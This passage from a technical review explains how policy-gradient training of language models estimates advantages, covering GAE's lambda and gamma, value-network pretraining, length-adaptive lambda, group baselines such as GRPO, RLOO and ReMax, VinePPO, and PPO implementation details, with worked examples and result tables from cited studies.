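Suppose a model writes a 60-token solution, makes an arithmetic slip at token 40 and gets the answer wrong, for a reward of 0. Suppose also that γ = 1 and an accurate value network predicts 0.5 before the slip and 0.1 after it. Then $\delta$ is −0.4 at token 40, −0.1 at the last token and zero everywhere else. With λ = 0, only those two tokens have nonzero advantages. With λ = 1, each of the first 40 tokens gets an advantage of −0.5 and each of the last 20 gets −0.1, so the sound steps before the slip are penalized as much as the slip itself. With λ = 0.95, the penalty is smaller for tokens further before the slip, at about −0.26 for token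 30 and −0.06 for token 1.

Both γ and λ shrink the influence of later events, but Schulman and colleagues distinguish how they introduce bias. A γ below 1 biases the gradient however good the value network is, because it makes late rewards count for less and so changes the quantity being estimated. A λ below 1 introduces bias only when the value network is wrong, because if the network is right, every $k$-step estimate is right on average, and so is any weighted average of them. The researchers think this is why the best λ in their experiments was lower than the best γ.

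"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" also describes GAE as a change to the reward. Replacing $r_t$ with $\delta_t$ turns a delayed effect into an immediate one, because a good value network's estimate drops as soon as the robot stumbles, before it hits the floor. The factor $\gamma\lambda$ then cuts off effects that arrive more than roughly $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps later, on the assumption that they are mostly noise.

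### The evidence from robots

Schulman and colleagues averaged 21 runs with different random seeds on cart-pole, the pole-balancing task, and got the best results with γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99. For the running humanoid, the best γ was 0.99 to 0.995, and the best λ over nine runs was 0.96 to 0.99. For the humanoid's settings, the cutoff $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ is 20 to 67 steps, or 0.2 to 0.7 seconds of movement. The humanoid earned a reward at every step, so a torque could affect quite a few rewards within that time.

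The other tests required so much computation that they were limited to five runs per setting, with γ fixed at 0.995. A four-legged robot learned to walk better with λ = 0.96 than with λ = 0 or without a value network. When the humanoid had to get up from lying on its back, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 gave about the same result. The evidence for an intermediate λ was therefore good but not consistent, even on robots. The researchers had stronger evidence against λ = 0, whose bias they found prohibitive.

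The value network in these experiments learned from full returns, equivalent to λ = 1, while the policy used a lower λ, a detail that became important ten years later. Schulman and colleagues also tried λ-weighted targets for the value network and noticed no difference.

### The same λ with one reward at the end

Researchers training language models set γ to 1 and generally kept λ at 0.95. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still gives this pair as the standard, on the grounds that the value network becomes accurate after some initial training. Dropping the discount makes sense for text because, with γ = 0.995, the reward for a correct answer 1,000 tokens away would shrink to less than 1% of its value, and a model could raise its return by writing less.

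The λ of 0.95 is harder to defend. If a response of $T$ tokens is rewarded only at the last token, and the value network predicts the same number everywhere, all the temporal-difference errors except the last are zero. The first token receives that last error multiplied by $0.95^{T-1}$. In a 24-token continuation, like those in the 2019 GPT-2 experiments, the first token gets about 31% of the error. In a 75-token summary it gets about 2%. The share falls to 0.6% at a distance of 100 tokens and about $5\times10^{-23}$ at 1,000, and reasoning models often write many thousands of tokens.

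The decay doesn't matter if the value network is accurate, since each token's own $\delta$ then carries the right credit. It causes problems when the network has not yet learned which partial solutions are promising, as is likely early in training. The robots could learn from rewards at every step during that period.

### A value network that started out wrong

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance ran into this problem with long chains of thought (CoT). In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, they trained Qwen2.5-32B mainly on competition mathematics and tested it on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). With standard PPO, accuracy fell as soon as training began, and responses became much shorter. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of length, so the researchers suspected that the advantage estimates were causing the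 shortening.

"What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT? Value Optimization Holds the Secret" reports that tokens had more positive advantages the earlier they came in the response. It traces this to the common practice of initializing the value network from the reward model. Both networks map text to a number, but a reward model learns to score only complete responses, and it tends to score unfinished text lower the more is missing. When it is used as a value network, its predictions rise as the response gets longer, so almost every temporal-difference error $\delta$ is positive regardless of the content. If the predictions rise by 0.01 per token, with $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.95$, this bias adds about $0.01/(1-0.95)=0.2$ to the advantage of a token far from the end, but only about 0.045 to that of a token with five rises left.

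Yuan and colleagues argue that this preference for early tokens pushed the model towards short responses. They don't work out the mechanism in detail, but responses stopped getting shorter once they corrected the value network, which supports their explanation.

The correction, value pretraining, happens before reinforcement learning begins. A fixed policy generates responses, and the value network learns to predict their full returns, with λ = 1. Its loss falls quickly at first, as the predictions reach the right range, then more slowly. The researchers think the slow phase is when the network learns which tokens help. In their test, AIME scores after 100 steps of reinforcement learning were 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100, and 25.1% with 150. They suspect overfitting at 150 steps.

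Pretraining alone doesn't stop the decay. If the value network is still trained on targets computed with λ = 0.95, the final reward hardly reaches the early positions, and the network trains there mostly on its own predictions. Yuan and colleagues therefore used λ = 1 for the value network's targets and kept 0.95 for the policy's advantages. They reasoned that regression works well even with noisy targets, whereas noise in the policy gradient slows training that is already expensive. The 2015 robot experiments had already separated the two in this way, though Yuan and colleagues present the technique as new.

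They called the combination Value-Calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. With a context limit of about 8,000 tokens it scored 41.9% on AIME, compared with 5.6% for standard PPO and 35.8% for GRPO. With 16,000 tokens it scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. Varying only the policy's λ gave:

| Policy's λ (value network at λ = 1) | AIME score, % |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1 | 29.4 |

In the ablation for separate λs, the result "without" the separation matches the bottom row of this table on three of four measures, including the AIME score. The ablation therefore probably shows how much performance drops when the policy uses λ = 1, and provides little evidence about a value network trained with λ = 0.95. Yuan and colleagues also claim that any value function can be used in the policy's estimate without adding bias. But their derivation removes only the baseline $-V(s_t)$ and leaves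 the network's predictions inside the $k$-step returns, so the condition from 2015 still applies when λ is below 1.

### A λ that depends on length

A month later, an overlapping team at ByteDance made the policy's λ depend on the length of the response. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, noted that a fixed λ treats a short answer and a long proof very differently. The weights in GAE add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 20 for λ = 0.95 regardless of length. They made this sum proportional to the length $l$ instead:

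$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}=\alpha l,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

With their α of 0.05, λ is 0.95 for a 400-token response, 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. (The formula breaks down below 20 tokens, where λ would be negative.)

This helps early tokens less than one might expect. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for long responses the first token's weight on the full return approaches $e^{-1/\alpha}$, whatever the length. At α = 0.05 that is $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths. The final reward directly affects the advantage estimates for roughly the last twentieth of the response, and the estimates for earlier tokens still depend on the value network. The method therefore relies mostly on pretraining and λ = 1 targets having made that network good enough.

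On AIME 2024, with scores averaged over 32 attempts, the bet paid off. VAPO reached 60.4% from the same Qwen base model, and three repeated runs peaked between 60% and 61%. The comparison figures were 47% for DeepSeek's run with GRPO and 50% for DAPO, another method without a value network. Yue and colleagues then removed VAPO's seven changes to PPO one at a time:

| Version | AIME 2024 score, % |
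|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Without separate λs | 33 |
| Without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| Without the changed clipping range | 46 |
| Without equal weight for all tokens in a batch | 53 |
| Without an imitation loss on correct responses | 54 |
| Without several responses per prompt | 55 |

The three largest losses come from removing the changes to value learning and GAE. Here the drop without separate λs does seem to reflect the value network's training, because Yue and colleagues attribute it to the decay of the reward signal. The seven losses add up to 123 points, but the whole gain over PPO is only 55, so the changes evidently depend on one another. The 15 points lost without length-adaptive λ therefore don't show how much it would add to another recipe.

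In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, Shao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) question the theory behind the method. They ask whether $1-1/(\alpha l)$ is optimal in any sense or just a well-tuned heuristic, and how sensitive the results are to α. They doubt that a value network can stay accurate on unfamiliar lines of reasoning, and suggest that it might forget rare but important ones as the policy changes. They also ask whether GAE can assign blame precisely enough when one early mistake ruins thousands of later tokens. These are reasonable questions, but the paper contains no proofs or experiments, and it misdescribes VAPO's group sampling as sorting problems by type or difficulty. The question about α was the easiest to test, and researchers tested it in 2026.

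### Setting λ to 1

Other researchers avoided the problem by setting λ to 1. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5 models using ordinary PPO with γ = 1 and λ = 1, no value pretraining and no KL penalty. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, slightly above the 47% of DeepSeek's run from the same base model, in a tenth as many training steps. The training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8 with λ = 1, whereas with λ = 0.95 both the reward and the response length rose slowly and fluctuated. A γ below 1 made responses shorter and lowered final performance.

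The drawback is less precise credit assignment within a response. As in the 60-token example, even with a perfect value network, the correct opening of a failed solution is penalized for a later mistake. Only averaging over many responses can correct this, since other responses with the same opening will succeed.

That averaging is in one respect easier for text than for running robots. A humanoid's rewards add up over the episode, so its returns can vary widely, whereas a checked answer earns 1 or 0 however long the response is. Wei and colleagues show that with a bounded final reward, the variance of the plain gradient estimate grows at most linearly with the number of steps, while the standard bounds for accumulated rewards grow with its cube. This removes only part of the original reason for a low λ, because the variance can still grow with length.

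At least two differences between the experiments could plausibly explain why Hu's result seems to contradict Yuan's table, where λ = 1 was the worst setting for the policy. Yuan and colleagues had pretrained their value network, so bootstrapping from it was safer. Hu and colleagues started theirs from the base model with a random output layer, and they averaged each policy update over 8,192 responses (64 for each of 128 prompts), which removes much of the noise that a lower λ is meant to reduce. Nobody has tested this explanation directly on these two setups.

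In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out that several earlier studies compared λ = 1 only with values that nearly eliminate the final reward signal, and that DeepSeek-R1's developers reported comparing only 0.95 and 1. Venkatraman and colleagues used λ = 1 in all their main experiments at Mistral AI, but in one side test they tried 0.999888, chosen so that about 40% of the final reward signal would reach the first token of an 8,192-token response. At the same length, λ = 0.99 would leave about $10^{-36}$ of the signal. On a set of procedurally generated reasoning problems, λ = 0.999888 gave significantly higher rewards than λ = 1, averaged over two seeds.

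Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, reached a similar conclusion with length-adaptive λ. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on validation problems then declined markedly. Setting λ to 1 prevented the decline but slowed learning. The best compromise was the VAPO formula with α = 0.4. With this setting, about 8% of the final reward reaches the first token directly, compared with almost none under VAPO's own α.

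### Bias, batch size and agents

Wei and colleagues, at Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, tested different amounts of bootstrapping on both robots and language models. Their more than 1,200 training runs covered two control tasks (swinging up a pendulum and the two-legged runner HalfCheetah), short mathematics problems, and agents that carry out tasks in a computer terminal. They moved all the reward in the control tasks to the last step, which gave the robots the same kind of problem as a language model. All the PPO runs trained the value network with λ = 1 and used length-adaptive λ for the policy, with α up to 1.5. The baseline was GRPO, which doesn't bootstrap.

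Their analysis starts from the direction of the gradient. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between an estimator's average gradient and the true one, and let ν measure its noise relative to the size of that average. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

A larger batch shrinks the noise term but can't raise the result above $c$. Bootstrapping from an imperfect value network tends to lower both ν and $c$, so it should help with small batches and hurt with large ones. The researchers checked this on HalfCheetah against a reference gradient computed from about two million episodes. Every PPO estimator had a lower $c$ than GRPO, and with heavy bootstrapping (α = 0.1), $c$ fell further during training.

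The training results mostly fit this pattern. On the mathematics problems, GRPO overtook PPO with α = 0.1 at batches of 1,024 responses or more, but only caught up with PPO at α = 0.5 and 1.5. For the terminal agents, PPO with either larger α led GRPO by up to 5.9 percentage points at batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. The agent results come from one training run per setting. In the control tasks, removing bootstrapping altogether gave almost the same results as α = 1.5. These results answer Shao's question about sensitivity by showing that α matters and that the best choice depends on how many responses are available per update.

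That bears on agents in particular. Their episodes can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and each one is expensive to collect, which favours small batches and therefore some bootstrapping. It also makes the value network's errors more important. *SeeUPO* (2026) gives a bound on GAE's bias that is proportional to the network's largest error, multiplied by

$$\frac{1+\gamma-2\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma\lambda}.$$

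For γ below 1, raising λ reduces this factor towards 1. But at γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, the factor equals 2 for every λ below 1, so the bound gives no basis for choosing between λ = 0.95 and λ = 0.9999.

Another option is for GAE to treat each turn, meaning one message from the model, as a single action. The terminal agents in Wei's experiments averaged 26 to 30 turns per episode. With a λ of 0.95, about 23% of the final reward reaches the first of 30 turns, far more than would reach the first of 30,000 tokens. Turn-PPO, which Junbo Li and colleagues published in 2026, estimates advantages per turn, and Wei and colleagues cite it among studies that found PPO stronger than GRPO on longer tasks. The drawback is that all tokens in a turn share one advantage, so a mistake in the middle of a turn gets the same advantage as the rest of it.

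## Value networks and the baselines that replaced them

With λ = 1, the value network only supplies a baseline. For a language model, that baseline takes a lot of memory and compute because the network is typically as large as the policy. Starting in 2023, several research groups dropped the network and calculated the baseline from extra responses to the same prompt.

### Why robots needed the network

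A state of the simulated humanoid is a set of 33 real numbers, and the same set almost never occurs twice, so a state's value can't be estimated by averaging the returns from earlier visits to it. A neural network can still estimate the value because it predicts similar values for similar postures. It was also easy to train. The network that Schulman and colleagues used had roughly 10,000 parameters, and each batch of humanoid data gave it 50,000 training examples, one per time step.

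Their robot experiments included a condition called "No VF", for "no value function". Despite its name, this condition had a baseline, which was the average return at each time step over all the episodes in the batch. This average reflects how much time is left, but not whether the robot is walking steadily or about to fall over. With λ = 0.96, the value network beat the average-return baseline on both tasks that included the comparison, walking on four legs and getting up off the floor, with five runs per setting. The network also helped with getting up at λ = 1, where the two conditions differ only in the baseline, so using the robot's state in the baseline was useful in itself.

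Schulman and colleagues limited the size of the value network's updates so that it would not overfit the latest batch. They also updated the policy before the value network. If the value network were updated first and fitted the batch perfectly, every temporal-difference error would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

### Several responses to one prompt

In text generation, the prompt is a state that can be revisited as often as needed. A program can give the model the same prompt eight times and average the rewards to get an unbiased estimate of the prompt's value. If each of $k$ responses is correct with probability $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$, or about 0.15 for $p=0.25$ and $k=8$. This estimate is rough, but it requires no second network and always reflects the current policy, whereas a value network has to be trained further each time the policy changes.

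Removing the value network saves a lot of memory. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) report in *ReMax* that the value network and everything needed to train it took 46% of GPU memory when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO. The reward model, which is run but not trained, took 4%. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the value network for a model of that size at 112 gigabytes, or 16 bytes per parameter, including the optimizer's data.

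The value of the starting state would have been a poor baseline for the humanoid because every episode began near the same reference pose, so the value would hardly have changed between episodes. But mathematics problems range from easy to nearly impossible, and subtracting the average reward for a prompt removes the part of the reward that reflects only the problem's difficulty.

ReMax needs just one extra response. It samples a response $y$ as usual, then generates a second one by taking the likeliest token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. The advantage of the whole sampled response is

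$$\hat A=r(x,y)-r(x,y^{\text{greedy}}).$$

A baseline computed from the greedy response adds no bias, because that response depends on the prompt and the policy but not on the sampled tokens. Li and colleagues chose this design partly because text generation is fast. Generating one more response takes little time, whereas a game of StarCraft II, their example of an ordinary reinforcement-learning task, is slow to simulate.

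REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $k$ responses and trains on all of them. The baseline for each is the mean reward of the others:

$$\hat A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j.$$

Kool and colleagues proposed this estimator in "Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!" (2019), and Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to RLHF.

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the mean of the whole group, including the response's own reward:

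$$\hat A_i=r_i-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}r_j.$$

It then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a normalization step that the example below leaves out.

All three baselines also cancel any arbitrary offset that a learned reward model can add to the rewards of all responses to a prompt. *DeepSeekMath* makes a similar argument for GRPO, that comparing responses within a group matches how reward models learn.

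### Eight responses, two of them correct

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and gets it right twice.

| | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Group-mean advantage | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Mean of the other seven | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 |
| Leave-one-out advantage | 0.857 | −0.286 |

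The leave-one-out advantages are larger by a factor of 8/7 in both columns. This holds for any rewards, because

$$r_i-\frac1k\sum_j r_j=\frac{k-1}{k}\Big(r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j\Big).$$

The group mean breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the response it corrects, but this only multiplies the expected gradient by $(k-1)/k$, leaving its direction unchanged. With a fixed group size, a slightly higher learning rate compensates.

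In the same example, ReMax gives correct responses an advantage of 0 and wrong ones −1 if the greedy answer is right, or 1 and 0 if the greedy answer is wrong. The estimate is still unbiased, but with rewards of 0 and 1, either all the correct responses or all the wrong ones contribute nothing to it.

If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every group-mean and leave-one-out advantage is zero and the reward gives no signal. For $k$ responses to a question the model solves with probability $p$, the chance of this is $p^k+(1-p)^k$. With eight responses, it is about 10% for a question the model solves a quarter of the time and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time, so most of the compute used on hard questions is wasted. Sampling 64 responses cuts the 66% to about 4% but takes eight times the compute. A value network would still produce a small signal even then. If it predicted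 0.05 for the hard question and all eight attempts failed, each would start with an advantage of −0.05.

### How much the network was contributing

Ahmadian and colleagues claimed that a pretrained policy needs little noise reduction, and tested this by varying λ in PPO on a chat task with a Llama model. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ was lowered to 0.95, 0.5 and 0.

They also compared baselines. The table shows how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred a model's output to a reference text, in percent.

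| Method | Baseline | Summaries (Pythia) | Chat (Pythia) | Chat (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, $k=4$ | mean of the other three | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, $k=2$ | the other response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE | moving average of all rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient, λ = 1 | value network | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | value network | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative. REINFORCE subtracted a single running average that did not depend on the prompt or the text generated so far. It did at least as well as a policy gradient with a trained value network, so the network apparently contributed very little on these tasks.

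RLOO's lead over PPO is harder to interpret. RLOO samples several responses per prompt, so some of its advantage may come from having more data at each step. PPO's Llama chat replies averaged only 16 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO with four responses, which suggests that this PPO run had a problem that better tuning might have avoided. Ahmadian and colleagues also did not check GPT-4's judgments against human ones.

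Li and colleagues report that ReMax matched or beat PPO, and they suggest that easier tuning may be the reason. ReMax has no value network and doesn't repeat updates on each batch, so it removes four of PPO's settings: the clipping range, GAE's λ, the value network's learning rate and the number of passes over each batch. It ran about 1.6 times as fast as PPO on Llama-2-7B. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with ReMax won 94.78% of its comparisons with OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. This was the best result for an open model of that size at the time. It shows that the method works well, but it isn't a comparison with PPO.

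GRPO's first results came from a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek's researchers had already fine-tuned on worked solutions. They trained it on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 responses per question and scoring them with a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a benchmark of Chinese problems that were not part of this training.

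DeepSeekMath compared GRPO with forms of rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers and ignores the wrong ones, using a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters. GRPO did better than a version of rejection sampling that sampled from the current policy throughout training. GRPO's baseline is one plausible reason, because without a baseline a wrong answer with reward 0 has no effect on the gradient. However, GRPO also used graded scores from a reward model, while rejection sampling used only right or wrong, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the baseline from that of the graded scores.

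### The same advantage for every token

The drawback of these methods is that they give every token in a response the same advantage. In the eight-response example, every token in a wrong solution gets −0.25, including those in any sound opening lines, and every token in a correct solution gets 0.75, including those in any pointless detour.

A good value network can do better even with λ = 1. In the earlier example of a slip at token 40, the network penalized the tokens after the slip much less than those before it. Ahmadian and colleagues consider this extra detail unnecessary when the reward applies only to the full response. The DeepSeek experiments suggest that more detailed feedback does help in mathematics. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO with a reward for each reasoning step outperformed GRPO with a single reward at the end.

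Finer credit can help, but a value network can provide it only if its estimates are accurate within a response. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether the estimates of PPO's value networks were accurate in this way. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model and the 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath on MATH and GSM8K. To estimate the true value of an unfinished solution, they had the model complete it 256 times and took the share of correct answers, which has a standard error of at most about 0.03.

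For the larger model on MATH, the value network often rated hopeless solutions as promising and vice versa. Few of its predictions were within 0.05 of the true value at first, but the share rose to about 65% over training. Its errors were larger towards the end of a solution. The researchers suspect that the network had memorized the openings, which resemble its training data, and could not generalize to the more varied later steps. In the most direct test, they sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the network gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did little better than chance (one in five).

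By the usual measure, these networks were well trained. Their predictions accounted for 70% to 90% of the variation in returns (an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9). The two findings are compatible if most of that variation lies between easy and hard problems, because a network could then score well by recognizing hard problems, even if it could not tell a good next step from a bad one. Kazemnejad and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for the success of group baselines, which measure a problem's difficulty without a value network.

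Their own method, VinePPO, keeps PPO and replaces the network with sampling. At the start of each reasoning step, the current policy completes the solution $K$ times, and the mean reward is the estimated value:

$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}R(\eta_i),$$

where $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$ are the completions. The advantage of a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it, and all tokens in the step share that advantage. The completions serve only to estimate values, and the policy doesn't train on them. The resulting gradient is unbiased for any $K$, even 1, and the default was 9.

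The method relies on restoring an intermediate state by feeding the prefix back to the model. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, notes that re-reading a text can leave the model in a slightly different internal state from the one it had while writing, and recommends measuring how much repeated replays differ.

VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time. Most of these accurate estimates must have been for solutions that were almost certain to succeed or fail, since nine samples cannot give an estimate within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5. Still, the method consistently identified the best of five next steps, and it reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets. Accuracy also rose as $K$, the number of samples per estimate, increased from 1 to 3 to 9.

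The comparison with PPO is unusually clean because VinePPO used settings tuned for PPO and changed only the value estimates. Each VinePPO training step took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. Yet VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the smaller model and about two thirds for the larger. Kazemnejad and colleagues argue more generally that methods borrowed from control were suited to policies with random weights, which gain most from more experience and make precise gradients a poor use of computing, while a capable language model may gain more from fewer, more accurate updates.

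The compute required grows quickly with solution length. A solution with 10 steps requires 90 extra completions. A solution ten times as long, with ten times as many steps, requires ten times as many completions, each about ten times as long, so the compute rises roughly a hundredfold. This is a serious obstacle for models that reason over thousands of tokens.

### Small critics and long tasks

Kazemnejad and colleagues first published these tests in October 2024, before value pretraining and VAPO, so the results may not apply to networks trained with those techniques. Other work tries to shrink the value network. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained policies with critics several times smaller than the policies themselves. Researchers in control had usually shrunk the policy and kept the critic large. Liu and colleagues argue that a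 small critic is feasible for text because pretraining has already given it useful representations of language.

A single critic with 0.6 billion parameters improved an 8-billion-parameter policy, though less than a full-size critic did. One with 1.7 billion could guide the 8-billion policy but not a 14-billion one. Averaging several critics, the standard remedy in control, barely helped at first. Robot critics start from different random weights and so make different errors, but these critics started from the same pretrained model and made nearly identical predictions. Liu and colleagues fixed this by splitting the responses to each prompt between two critics, so that both trained on every prompt but on different responses. Using more than two critics brought little further gain.

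With a 14-billion-parameter policy and two 4-billion-parameter critics, AsyPPO scored about 3 points higher than GRPO on average across four mathematics benchmarks. Compared with PPO using a full-size critic, it used about 20% less peak memory and took around 20 seconds less per training step.

The 3 points come from more than better value estimates. AsyPPO also skips policy updates at the 20% of tokens where the critics agree most, on the theory that there is little left to learn there, and it changes the entropy bonus at the tokens where they disagree most. In a separate test with a smaller policy, skipping those updates alone added about 6 points. That gain is arguably a benefit of having critics, since GRPO has none whose disagreement it could measure. But it is little evidence that the critics rank reasoning steps any better than the ones Kazemnejad and colleagues tested. All the models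 came from the Qwen3 family, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they should repeat the experiments with more random seeds.

AsyPPO worked best with about 32 responses per prompt, so it did not save on sampling either. Needing fewer samples matters most for agents. Li and colleagues could assume that an extra response took little time or compute, but an agent's episode is long and may include waiting for programs to finish. A group baseline also requires several attempts from the same starting point, which means resetting the files and programs each time. VinePPO would have to restore them in the middle of an episode, because the text is no longer the whole state. A value network learns from all tasks together and can supply a baseline for a single attempt, so the same number of episodes can cover more tasks.

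In the terminal-agent experiments by Wei and colleagues, PPO's lead over GRPO disappeared at the largest batch size, as one would expect if the value network mainly makes up for a shortage of samples.

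## Normalization and other implementation details

OpenAI's published PPO code contained several steps that the 2017 paper left out or barely described, including advantage normalization. Two studies from 2020 found that some of these steps greatly affected results on MuJoCo, although advantage normalization was not one of them. Language-model researchers adopted many of these steps, and GRPO changed advantage normalization in a way that affects which problems the model learns from.

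### PPO with and without its extras

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) lists nine additions in OpenAI's PPO code, such as scaling the rewards, normalizing the observations and lowering the learning rate during training. The standard version of TRPO had none of them, so PPO's better results might have come from the additions rather than from clipping. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained both algorithms with and without the additions. Each average reward below is based on at least 80 agents.

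| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Standard PPO beats standard TRPO by 501, 470 and 220 points on the three tasks. Without the additions, PPO is 56 points behind TRPO on Walker2d and only 99 and 88 points ahead on the other two tasks, so the additions explain most of PPO's lead. TRPO with additions beats PPO on Humanoid, but this result is less informative because the researchers searched for the best combination of additions for TRPO and used OpenAI's standard set for PPO.

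They also removed clipping from PPO but kept a tuned set of additions. This version scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, better on every task than PPO with clipping and no additions. It was close to full PPO on Hopper and Humanoid but 425 points behind on Walker2d, so clipping may still have helped there.

A further test on Humanoid and Walker2d covered all 16 combinations of four additions. The highest rewards required reward scaling, learning-rate decay and a particular initialization of the networks. The fourth addition, value clipping, had no clear benefit.

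### A study of 250,000 agents

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, built more than 50 implementation choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. Varying one choice at a time can mislead because the best value for one, such as the learning rate, may depend on another, such as the batch size. But the agents hardly learned when the researchers varied everything at random, so the researchers sorted the choices into eight groups, sampled settings at random within one group, and kept the rest at values known to work. For each option they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best score someone could expect from trying 20 random settings of the other choices in the group.

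The most surprising finding was the importance of initialization. Smaller weights in the policy's last layer improved performance on Humanoid by 66%. The researchers recommend making these weights 100 times smaller, so that the robot's initial torques are centred on zero whatever it observes. Normalizing observations was crucial on every task except Hopper. Normalizing the value network's outputs was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d.

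Normalizing advantages made little difference. One likely reason is that it divides every advantage in a minibatch (the portion of data used for one gradient step) by the same number. This changes the length of the gradient but not the relative weight of each action, and the Adam optimizer rescales gradients anyway.

The choice of loss still mattered. PPO's loss beat the alternatives, including the plain policy gradient, on four of the five tasks. The comparison did not include TRPO.

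### The details that reached language models

*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, from the ICLR Blog Track, lists 13 details that apply to every task, nine for continuous actions, and others for Atari and special cases. It also shows that results varied between versions of OpenAI's own code, with an average score on the Atari game Breakout of 275 in the original paper, 114 after a 2018 revision, and 409 in the guide's own tests of the final version.

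Two projects did similar work for language models. In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Hugging Face reimplemented OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 code and closely matched the original learning curves on the style tasks. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's later work on summarizing Reddit posts in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

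Reward scaling keeps rewards, and hence the value network's targets, in a manageable range. The MuJoCo code divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards. It does not subtract the mean, because doing so would change how much a robot gains by staying upright for longer. OpenAI's GPT-2 code instead shifted and scaled the reward model's output to have mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the original model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes normalizing rewards with the mean and variance of past rewards, then clipping the result. The scale matters more for text because the KL penalty is subtracted from the reward model's score, so doubling the score halves the penalty's relative weight.

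OpenAI's code normalized, or "whitened", advantages within each minibatch for both robots and text. For text, it also whitened the rewards, but then added their mean back. *OpenRLHF* (2024) describes a widely used open-source program that computes the normalization statistics for advantages over the whole batch.

Value clipping applies PPO's clipping idea to the value network. If $V$ is the new prediction, $V_{\text{old}}$ the one before the update and $V_{\text{targ}}$ the target, the loss is

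$$\max\big[(V-V_{\text{targ}})^2,\ (\mathrm{clip}(V,\,V_{\text{old}}-\varepsilon,\,V_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon)-V_{\text{targ}})^2\big].$$

With value-loss clipping, moving a value prediction towards its target stops reducing the loss once the prediction has moved more than $\varepsilon$. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that clipping hurt performance at every threshold they tried, but OpenAI's GPT-2 code and the recipe in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* both used it.

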